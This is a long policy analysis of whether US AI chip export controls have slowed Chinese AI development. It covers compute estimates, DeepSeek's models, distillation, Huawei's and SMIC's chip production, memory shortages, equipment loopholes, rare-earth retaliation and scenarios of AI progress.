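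The formula also assumes one giant training run, which is increasingly outdated. Laboratories now spend much of their compute on post-training, in which a model that has already learned from a large body of text is trained in particular skills. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training will rise from 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent in late 2026, while initial training falls from 67 to 7 per cent. Experiments also take compute, and a company that can run ten times as many will probably find better methods sooner. A chip shortage may therefore slow the discovery of algorithms as well as the training of models.

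### Where Chinese companies get their compute

Chinese companies buy some chips legally, use domestic ones, obtain others through smugglers or rent them abroad. Huawei has also used chips that TSMC made for it without knowing who the real customer was. Public estimates of these quantities are rough and cover different years. The table converts them into H100s by processing speed:

| Source | Estimate | Roughly equivalent to |
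|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases in 2024 | 1 million H20s | 150,000 H100s |
| Legal purchases, quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 80,000 H100s, if all were H200s at $30,000 |
| Domestic production in 2025 | At most 200,000 Huawei chips | 160,000 H100s |
| Smuggling in 2024 | 140,000 chips, but possibly as few as 10,000 or several hundred thousand | 140,000 H100s, if all were that fast |
| Made at TSMC through intermediaries | Nearly 3 million chips | Up to 1.2 million H100s |
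| Remote access | Two-fifths of China's total | Unknown |

The H20 figure is a common estimate among analysts. A million H20s would equal 1.2 million H100s if measured by memory speed instead. The Huawei figure is Kessler's from June 2025, and the next section covers whether Huawei can make far more.

McGuire told ChinaTalk that China had "illicitly made millions of chips at TSMC", and in 2025 Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, put the number at close to three million. These were the processor pieces of Huawei's Ascend chips, ordered through a company that did not appear to be acting for Huawei. Huawei joins two of them to make a chip with about four-fifths of an H100's speed, so three million pieces would equal about 1.2 million H100s. That TSMC figure is a ceiling because some chips fail during assembly and every one needs scarce high-bandwidth memory. The pieces also went into chips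 that count as Huawei's production, so adding the TSMC and Huawei rows would count some chips twice.

CNAS made the smuggling estimate in 2025. Its range is so wide because researchers have to infer smuggling from court cases, market prices and unusual trade flows. In ChinaTalk, McGuire ranked Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia as the third-, fourth-, fifth- and eighth-largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. But some of those imports went to data centres that openly rented chips to Chinese customers, which was legal, and others served local customers, so researchers cannot identify smuggled chips from import figures alone.

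ChinaTalk does not explain how it estimated that two-fifths of Chinese companies' compute is rented. If the figure is right, losing all rented chips would leave them with 60 per cent of their present compute and lengthen the delay by about four and a half months (ln(1 ÷ 0.6) ÷ ln(4) years), or two and a half months if better algorithms are also counted. The November 2026 limit on rentals will have a smaller effect, because it still allows small contracts and does not apply to data centres in the United States.

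The US government could undo the gain by licensing exports. The 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November are equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, four times CNAS's central estimate for a year of smuggling. On these numbers, delivery of those chips matters more than whether customs officers catch another few thousand smuggled ones.

### DeepSeek's chips and costs

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, the following month. Critics of the controls cite both models as proof that the controls failed. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which saves a great deal of computing. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. That is less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 earlier in 2024. On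 a set of older tests that SemiAnalysis combined, V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 95.5.

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for a little under two months and put the cost at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. It later put the extra cost of R1 at $294,000. These figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and the chips themselves, which would have cost about $50 million at $25,000 each, though many people read them as the price of building a frontier AI company. DeepSeek's parent company had also bought some 10,000 A100s before the controls began.

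*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) treats DeepSeek's use of the H800 for V3 as evidence that Chinese companies can innovate under constraint. The constraint was mild, however, since the H800 calculates as fast as an H100. To help cope with the H800's slower links, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication. V3 is good evidence that the 2022 rule failed to keep capable chips out of China, but it provides little evidence of what DeepSeek could have done with H20s or Huawei chips alone.

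DeepSeek's efficiency is a more serious problem for the policy's defenders. Raschka estimates that R1 was 130 days behind the American frontier, even though DeepSeek used a small fraction of the compute that went into the largest American models. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with more compute could use them too.

DeepSeek's later record supports the defenders better. In the V3.2 paper, from December 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said the model knew less about the world than leading proprietary models because they had trained it with less compute. CAISI then put V4 Pro eight months behind, about twice Raschka's figure for R1. That would fit a delayed effect of the controls, as the H800s aged and American companies moved on to Blackwell chips. But the two figures are based on different measures, and other Chinese companies did better in the summer of 2026, so the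 increase is weak evidence of a trend.

### Learning from American models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error, so the new model can learn from worked solutions. DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows the benefit clearly, using two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. One copy, trained by attempting problems and being rewarded for success, solved 47 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. The other, trained on R1's answers with much less computing, solved 73 per cent.

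The teacher and student models in that experiment were both Chinese. The dispute is over how much Chinese companies have taken from American models, usually against the developers' terms of use. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way, and that American firms also help supply the data for training Chinese models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude, of which it attributed only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

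Judging by those numbers, distillation seems to matter mainly in post-training. If each exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, all 16 million would come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the text in V3's initial training. That is too little to build a large model from alone, but it is a lot for post-training, where a few hundred thousand good examples can change how a model reasons. Anthropic has reasons to stress the problem, because it competes with these companies and supports the controls, but it also has the records of the accounts involved.

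If distillation explains much of the short gap, the formula is missing a link between the two sides. A Chinese company might then release a comparable model a few months after each American one almost regardless of how many chips it has, because the delay depends on how long copying takes. It could not easily take the lead this way, since it would have no better model to copy. DeepSeek's R1 paper similarly says that pushing beyond existing limits might still require stronger base models and larger-scale training. Distillation may also help explain why Chinese models do worse on private tests, if a distilled model copies the original's answers to familiar problems better than its ability to handle new ones.

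### What Chinese laboratory leaders say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He also estimated that Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their training methods and data were less efficient. DeepSeek's next model suggests he was too pessimistic about training methods, at least at his own company.

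At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years. He said American compute was perhaps ten to a hundred times greater, and that his own team used most of its compute to serve customers, which left little for research. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, told the same audience that the gap might be widening. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Zhipu had allegedly delayed releases because it had less access to chips, and that the gap could reach nine months.

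Chinese lab leaders' complaints about a chip shortage are good evidence that the shortage hurts, but weaker evidence of how many months it has set them back. These leaders know their own constraints better than any outside analyst, and a company that wants investors and customers does not gain much by announcing that it is falling behind. But they also have some reason to complain, because a shortage is a respectable excuse for trailing and complaining may persuade Beijing to let in more Nvidia chips.

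Chinese laboratories have other disadvantages besides a shortage of chips. Qian writes that they pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one six years later. The chip shortage may explain some of this, since researchers prefer places where they can run experiments, but American companies would have offered more money anyway. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, credits compute for the American lead but also says the gap narrowed dramatically in 2025. Compute can hardly be the whole explanation if the lead shrank while American companies were building data centres at record speed.

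### China without the controls

Chinese models might have trailed American ones even without the controls, because American companies were richer and had started earlier. The measured gap of six months is therefore not necessarily the delay that the controls caused. By the formula, that delay depends on how far the controls reduced China's compute, which is uncertain because nobody can observe how much China would have had without them. If Chinese companies have a tenth of America's compute but would otherwise have had a third, the controls account for ten months of delay, or six with better algorithms. If they would otherwise have had a fifth, the controls account for six months, or a little over three with better algorithms.

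Comparing Chinese AI before and after the first controls in October 2022 does little to show whether they slowed it. ChatGPT came out soon afterward and changed what AI companies around the world were trying to build, and few people had measured the gap between US and Chinese AI before then.

Companies elsewhere that can buy chips freely are a more useful comparison. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind the frontier, about twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mistral, the leading French AI company, released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. It scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, well below the 139.3 that DeepSeek's R1 had scored four months earlier. Plentiful chips are evidently not enough to produce a leading model. Defenders of the controls could reasonably take this as a sign of how strong Chinese laboratories would be with better hardware, while critics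 could just as reasonably reply that hardware was never their main constraint. The comparison can't settle the question because Amazon and Mistral differ from Chinese companies in too many other ways.

Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied open AI projects on GitHub, a site for sharing software, around the dates of major American policy announcements. Copying rose by 0.143 per project per week among projects linked to China and by 0.012 among those linked to the United States, and the difference was largest around the chip controls. They also found that Chinese research shifted after 2022 towards methods that save compute. This is evidence that the controls changed what Chinese developers worked on, but it is only an association, and more copying does not show that Chinese models improved. If the shift helped researchers discover efficient methods sooner, it offset some of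 the delay the controls imposed.

Comparing Chinese companies could help show whether the controls have slowed them, because the rules have not affected them all equally. The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 and left most of its rivals off. Zhipu still had the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October 2026, which counts against the view that losing legal access to American chips is decisive. But it may have rented chips abroad, and if the reports of delayed releases are right, the chip shortage is affecting it now.

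The limit on rented compute could provide a cleaner test. Data centres above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and some Chinese laboratories depend on them much more than others. If the more dependent laboratories fall behind their Chinese rivals over the following year, the loss of compute is a likely cause, since all of them can read the same research and distil the same American models. The comparison would fail if the dependent laboratories moved their work to data centres in Virginia, or if Beijing let them have the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

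## Whether the controls have sped up China's own chip industry

Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Before the controls, Nvidia had nearly all of China's AI chip market. The controls have clearly given Chinese chip designers customers, but there is much less evidence that they have helped China make better chips. Shortages of advanced memory and chipmaking machines still hold the industry back.

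### What China was already doing

In 2015 Beijing published Made in China 2025, a plan to replace foreign technology in ten industries. The plan called for China to make 40 per cent of the chips it used by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. The research firm IC Insights put the 2020 figure at about 16 per cent, or 6 per cent counting only Chinese-owned companies. China fell short even though the government had by then launched two of its three national chip funds.

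American pressure on individual companies seems to have had more effect. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China in late 2023 that the Chinese memory maker YMTC had 800 people working full time on removing American suppliers from its supply chain in 2019, the year the first Trump administration blacklisted Huawei. In 2020 the administration stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Chris McGuire says in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei had designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip in 2019, and then made no AI chips until 2024.

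SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, began producing 14 nm chips in volume in 2019 and was making 7 nm chips by July 2022, three months before the controls. Huawei's celebrated 2023 phone therefore relied on a process and machines that SMIC already had. Four years after the controls began, the process SMIC uses for Huawei's newest AI chips is still 7 nm-class. SMIC might have slowed down without the controls, because each further step is harder without EUV lithography machines, which the Dutch had withheld since 2019. But SMIC advanced faster before October 2022 than after it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the controls accelerated Chinese manufacturing.

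### New customers for Chinese chips

The case for a backfire is much better on sales. Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, an optimistic analysis by a consultancy, has Huawei's AI chip revenue rising from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The first of those quarters was the last full one in which Chinese companies could freely buy Nvidia's H800, so the timing suggests that the ban mattered. (The later figure is hard to reconcile with $7.5 billion for the whole of 2025, since it would leave less than $2.8 billion for the first nine months.)

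Chinese companies also plan to keep switching to local chips. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) cites a June survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, whose firms spent 30 per cent of their AI chip budgets on local products and expected to spend 46 per cent over the following year. SMIC used 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, up from 68.1 per cent in early 2023, and was raising its prices. Tom's Hardware mostly credits the controls. However, SMIC's co-chief executive said the surge came mostly from power-management and other supporting chips, so the company's record revenue is weak evidence of how many AI processors it makes.

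Software may matter more in the long run. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips and gave Huawei's engineers early access, which it did not offer Nvidia or AMD. Critics of the controls had warned of this shift away from Nvidia's software, but so far it has mostly affected running models rather than training them. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek's earlier attempt to train a model on Huawei chips delayed the model.

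CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that the controls also led Beijing to spend heavily on research as well as factories. The government used to put most of its money into factories because it assumed Western technology would remain available. CSIS warns that the research could produce breakthroughs that leapfrog American chips. Its examples include a carbon-nanotube chip and a transistor made from a new material, but both are laboratory results, and neither is close to replacing silicon in an AI data centre.

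### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Public estimates of Huawei's output differ at least fourfold for 2025:

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | At most 200,000 | None given |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese-made memory alone |
| CFR, December 2025, central case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| CFR, December 2025, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
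| Huawei's reported target, May 2026 | None given | 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR |

Huawei says its 950PR performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as an H100. Huawei's target of 750,000 of these chips would match the computing power of about 380,000 H100s. That is well below the 600,000 H200s that were sitting in Hong Kong in November, though Huawei also makes other AI chips.

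The 2025 figures also overstate what China could make by itself, because Huawei was still using a stock of processors made by TSMC. Patel and colleagues expected that stock to run out by mid-2026.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. McGuire's analysis for CFR reached a similar figure using his high case for Huawei. In *AI Hardware Net Assessment* he calculated that Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match Nvidia's output in 2027. A standard silicon wafer fits roughly 80 processors the size of Huawei's. McGuire assumes, generously in his view, that 30 per cent of them work and that three-quarters of those survive packaging, which leaves 18 per wafer. Huawei would therefore need 11 million wafers a year. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output,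 Nikkei reports* (2026) gives China's target as 100,000 advanced wafers a month, up from fewer than 20,000. Reaching it would provide only 1.2 million wafers a year, and some of those would be used for phone chips.

The controls could backfire even if Huawei never matches Nvidia, since Nvidia supplies the whole world and Huawei mostly has to supply China. McGuire accepts that Huawei might make enough chips to support one competitive Chinese AI company. But China can't yet meet even its own demand. In July, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described SMIC's factories as a more immediate constraint than the quality of Chinese designs.

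AI chips are hard to make partly because they are large. If defects are scattered randomly across a wafer, the share of chips without a defect falls exponentially as chip area increases. A defect rate that leaves 30 per cent of Huawei's AI processors (about 665 square millimetres each) working would leave about 82 per cent of its phone processors (107 square millimetres) working. SMIC can therefore get far more saleable chips from a wafer by making phone processors. Patel and colleagues point out that other Chinese phone brands use TSMC, which leaves SMIC with more room for AI chips. The November 2026 foundry rule could reduce that room, because Xiaomi may have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers if it cannot get a licence to use TSMC.

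Patel and colleagues were more optimistic than McGuire about SMIC. They estimated its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, more than twice the figure in the Nikkei report, and thought SMIC would soon be able to make several million AI processors a year. Futurum expects Chinese AI processors to "break free" of foreign technology in 2027 or 2028. But its forecast relies heavily on Huawei's revenue growth, some of which comes from higher prices.

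Huawei's plans have improved since McGuire assessed them. In December 2025 he wrote that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. He expected Huawei to produce nothing better than Nvidia's H200 before the end of 2027. In September 2026 Huawei said that its next chip, the Ascend 960, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early and with double the performance, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If Huawei delivers, McGuire was too pessimistic about its design schedule.

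The gap in processing speed between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips remains large even on Huawei's own plans. According to Inc. Russia, the Ascend 980, due in 2029, will perform 7.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, about two-fifths as many as Nvidia's current Rubin chip. Its planned memory would be nearly 75 per cent faster than Rubin's, which would make the chip good at running models, but Huawei first has to secure a supply of the memory.

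### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory is now the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, needs eight stacks. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had obtained 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million of these chips, and that the Chinese memory maker CXMT could add only about 2 million stacks in 2026. They thought that with unlimited memory Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs that year.

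Chinese manufacturers have made some progress since then. CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, the type used in the H200, to several Chinese chip designers, and plans limited production by the end of 2026. But only 20 to 30 per cent of its stacks work, compared with about 70 per cent at South Korea's SK Hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). In tests, CXMT's samples performed more like the previous generation. Huawei sells AI chips with memory it designed itself and will not say who makes it. Tom's Hardware concludes that no Chinese company can yet produce HBM in volume.

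A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has made AI chips more expensive for Chinese buyers. *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (The Standard, 2026) cites people in the industry who say that Huawei raised the price of its forthcoming Ascend 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). They also say that Chinese firms buy HBM on the grey market for several times what foreign companies pay. HBM is scarce everywhere, so the controls do not explain the whole increase. The premium Chinese buyers pay on the grey market is better evidence that the ban is working.

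Results can be different for products that Washington does not restrict. CXMT, which sells ordinary memory, has become the world's fourth-largest supplier. It made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though much of that came from a worldwide memory shortage. CXMT caught up in ordinary memory while it could buy most of the equipment it wanted, but it has struggled with HBM.

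Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows through 2030. It thinks the main problem after that will be Huawei's processors, which will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's because SMIC lacks the machines to make denser chips.

### Which machines China can build

Lithography is the hardest step to replace. Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) says that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading lithography company, displayed a model of a new "dry" machine in November. The company says its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calls the switch to domestic chips irreversible. The machine would be real progress, but dry lithography is a generation behind immersion lithography, which uses a film of water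 between the lens and the wafer to make finer patterns. SMIC makes its 7 nm chips on immersion machines from ASML.

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a Chinese-made immersion lithography machine. Three months later Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. Khan's forecast that China would not have a competitive lithography industry by 2029 may still be right, but it looks less secure than it did.

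China is doing better with the machines that deposit and etch thin layers of material. Allen told The Wire China that Chinese firms copy foreign machines "millimeter for millimeter" and then contact the original manufacturers' parts suppliers. He expected them to approach the 2022 control limits for memory equipment in years, not decades. He guessed that EUV would take a decade or more, partly because the German company Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics, has agreed not to supply anyone else.

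### How the machines kept arriving

The controls on chipmaking equipment depended heavily on where a machine was going. Under the 2022 rule, an American company needed a licence to sell equipment to a factory that made advanced chips, but it could sell much of the same equipment without one to a factory that made older chips. BIS also listed particular factories and companies, so buyers could order through a sister company or a new site that was not on the list. In 2024 SemiAnalysis described two neighbouring SMIC buildings in Shanghai, only one of them restricted, joined by a bridge for carrying wafers.

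Huawei made good use of this system. According to Patel and colleagues, it bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. Export controls did not cover all the factories in its network. ASML could also still ship one of its immersion lithography models, the NXT:1980, to China, including to some SMIC sites. Patel and colleagues say this model can make 7 nm chips.

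Japan and the Netherlands often adopted matching controls six months after Washington, or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese companies ordered years' worth of machines, and Japanese suppliers charged them extra for fast delivery. Neither country controlled re-exports, so a machine could also reach China through a third country.

The industry association SEMI put spending on chipmaking equipment in China at about $28 billion in 2022, $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024. Much of this went to factories that make older chips, and some of it was for equipment that companies would otherwise have bought later. Allen says suppliers called it "non-market demand" because Chinese firms were buying machines before they had a plan to use them profitably. Even so, spending rose by more than three-quarters in the two years after a policy meant to restrict it.

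Officials had foreseen the stockpiling, which was one reason BIS rushed the 2022 rule. They also expected SMIC's advanced factory to shut down or shrink sharply as machines broke, because the rule cut the company off from American parts and maintenance. Instead, the factory kept running and improved its process. Allen reports that Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, was still predicting a decline more than a year after the rule. Allen thought a decline was still possible, but only if South Korea, an important source of parts, joined the controls.

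### Threatening to withhold the tools while selling them

Allen drew a broader criticism from this record in his Wire China interview. He said the United States could reasonably sell China almost everything and use the profits to stay ahead, or sell it almost nothing, so that China lacked the tools to replace American suppliers. Instead, the United States kept telling China that it meant to hold the country back, while letting it buy the means to catch up. Allen called this "the worst of all possible worlds" because it gave China every reason to replace American technology without preventing it from doing so.

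This criticism carries some weight because Allen supports export controls and had written one of the most favourable accounts of the 2022 rule. He thought the rule had this effect in practice, but he blamed the first Trump administration even more for frightening Chinese companies into action years earlier. He thought the new limits on Dutch immersion machines in October 2023 would make it harder for SMIC to expand its 7 nm production but would not close its existing factory.

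In December 2024 BIS tightened the equipment rules again and restricted HBM. *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024) is a ChinaTalk discussion recorded the day the rules came out. Jordan Schneider gave the rules a C+. He thought the October 2022 controls had been excellent and that the 2023 revision had fixed major faults in the chip rules. But he said the previous 18 months had made it clear that the controls were not slowing China's progress in making advanced chips, and he blamed delays and concessions to American toolmakers. Allen, another participant, thought the new package was stronger than the last one, but complained that Chinese buyers looked for loopholes all the time while Washington updated the rules once a year.

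They were right about the delay between 2 December, when BIS announced the HBM controls, and 31 December, when it required full compliance. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month. At eight stacks each, that is enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than Huawei shipped in all of 2025. The rule also left CXMT off the Entity List, though CXMT was China's best hope of making HBM.

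By September 2026, however, Chinese companies were short of HBM, so the ban did constrain them once the stockpile ran down. This makes Allen's choice between selling everything and selling nothing look too stark. Washington let China buy most of the machines it wanted but withheld EUV lithography and eventually HBM, the two things that limit Huawei most today. A partial embargo can work if it covers the items hardest to replace. The equipment China bought in the meantime still did lasting damage to the policy, because SMIC uses it to make the processors that Huawei is now trying to fit with memory.

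### What Beijing did when Washington offered chips

China's response to the H20 and H200 is a test of whether selling American chips keeps China dependent on them. Washington said in July 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell the H20 again. *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*, in The Decoder, reports that Nvidia had promised about 700,000 H20s to Chinese customers, but that Beijing told companies in August to stop buying them, citing security concerns. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders were insulted by Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted". In September China's internet regulator also told ByteDance and Alibaba to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China.

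McGuire argued in December 2025 that China had almost certainly refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get something better. That month China was offered the H200, a much better chip. Chinese officials held emergency meetings and considered making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each order, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In January, customs officers were told to keep the H200 out. In *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports*, Lilly quotes a source who called the message "basically a ban for now".

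Beijing later let in some of the chips. In July it was reportedly ready to approve a total of fewer than 200,000 for training models, and wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running them. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each by November, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. This looks more like rationing than a bargaining ploy, with Beijing importing enough to help its best laboratories and reserving the rest of the market for Huawei and its Chinese rivals. Beijing may also have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but that would not explain why it treated chips for training models differently from chips for running them.

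Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. The price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan, or $900,000. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards for about $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. These cards are weaker than H200s and need no American licence. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to expect only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had asked for.

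American officials apparently hoped that H200 sales would slow China's push to make its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found no sign of a slowdown by February. They expected the imports to help meet demand temporarily while Chinese production grew. The National Security Council had predicted much the same when it argued with the Treasury in 2021.

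That does not quite prove the Treasury wrong. Before October 2022, the Chinese government let its internet companies buy as many Nvidia chips as they liked, and they bought almost no others. By 2025 the United States had banned three successive generations of Nvidia's products for China, so the Chinese government had good reason to distrust a fourth. The sales of 2025 and 2026 show that loosening the controls does not restore China's dependence, but not whether that dependence would have lasted without the controls.

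### What American companies lost

Lost sales were the most predictable cost of the controls, and companies had warned about them. Economists at the New York Fed found that when Washington restricted a Chinese customer, the affected American suppliers lost an average of 2.5 per cent of their market value relative to other firms, or about $130 billion in total. Those losses reflect what investors feared in the weeks after each announcement, and investors proved too pessimistic about the largest companies.

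CSIS says the controls reduce the revenue that pays for research, but it gives no figures, and the companies' accounts show research spending rising. Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, spent about $2.8 billion on research in 2022 and $3.6 billion in 2025, and Nvidia's research budget grew much faster. Both companies might have spent even more if their sales to China had been unrestricted. But toolmakers earned a great deal from China in those years because the controls had gaps, so tighter controls could still hurt them.

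The November 2026 limit on rented chips may cost more. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could cut Nvidia's 2027 data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expects no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting for the same chips. If demand for AI chips fell and the shortage ended, however, the loss of Chinese customers would start to reduce Nvidia's revenue.

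CSIS also mentions that American and allied companies that sell less in China see less of what their Chinese competitors are doing. This loss is harder to measure in dollars, but it makes new export controls harder to write, because they depend on knowing what China can already make.

### Rare earths

China's most effective retaliation involved rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in the magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard drives. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. Its retaliation began with two other metals, gallium and germanium, which some kinds of chip contain. In July 2023 it announced that exporting them would require a licence, and on 3 December 2024, the day after the HBM rule, it banned their sale to the United States.

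In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. It was responding to Trump's tariffs, not to chip controls, but the resulting shortage soon affected chip policy. Ford had to stop production at its Chicago factory for a week in May because it lacked magnets, and in July Lutnick linked the return of H20 sales to China resuming magnet shipments.

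That autumn China responded directly to a US export control. On 29 September BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, a measure that closely resembled America's foreign direct product rule. Within weeks Trump and Xi agreed to suspend both measures for a year, which showed that China could make Washington lift an export control, at least temporarily.

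Officials had reason to foresee that China might retaliate by restricting rare earths. Sullivan had worried about retaliation in 2022, and China had held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and the United States still had no adequate alternative supply when China used its advantage in rare earths in 2025. After the November 2026 rule on rented chips, China's commerce ministry again promised countermeasures but did not say what they would be.

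## How far the answer depends on the speed of AI progress

Two people can agree on every fact about chips, Huawei and smuggling and still disagree about the controls because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. If AI can do most scientific research and military planning within three years, a lead of even six months might be decisive, and Chinese chip factories that catch up in the 2030s would be too late to matter. If AI instead improves slowly for 15 years, China would have time to make its own chips, the American lead would fade, and Nvidia might never win back its Chinese customers.

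In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal says AI's influence on geopolitics will depend on how the technology develops. He notes that many people who run AI laboratories expect the scaling laws to hold, in which case superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field, could arrive in three to five years. Buchanan says the 2022 controls made sense without assuming such rapid progress. Even if he is right, the value of the controls depends greatly on that assumption.

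American officials now use "superintelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, because Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the older term (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The Bureau of Industry and Security was following that order, not forecasting AI progress, when it used the term "super intelligence" chips to announce its November rule.

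### Sullivan and Feldman's worlds

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the government, tried to sort out these disagreements in the Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or stall for a long period, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier or planning to imitate. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds. They discuss chip controls mainly in the four where China is racing:

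| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence** | Tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability" | Essentially useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise still useful for buying time |
| **More limited AI** | Still valuable, provided they do not hinder sales of American AI elsewhere | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful |

On this account, the value of controls depends on how hard it is for China to catch up as well as on the speed of progress. Controls are worth having even without superintelligence if catching up is hard, but they can be nearly worthless even with superintelligence if it is easy. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Chinese companies trail by several months and learn a good deal from American models, which suggests that catching up is fairly easy, but Huawei makes far too few chips to replace Nvidia's. This combination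 is closest to the case in which Sullivan and Feldman think controls can still buy time.

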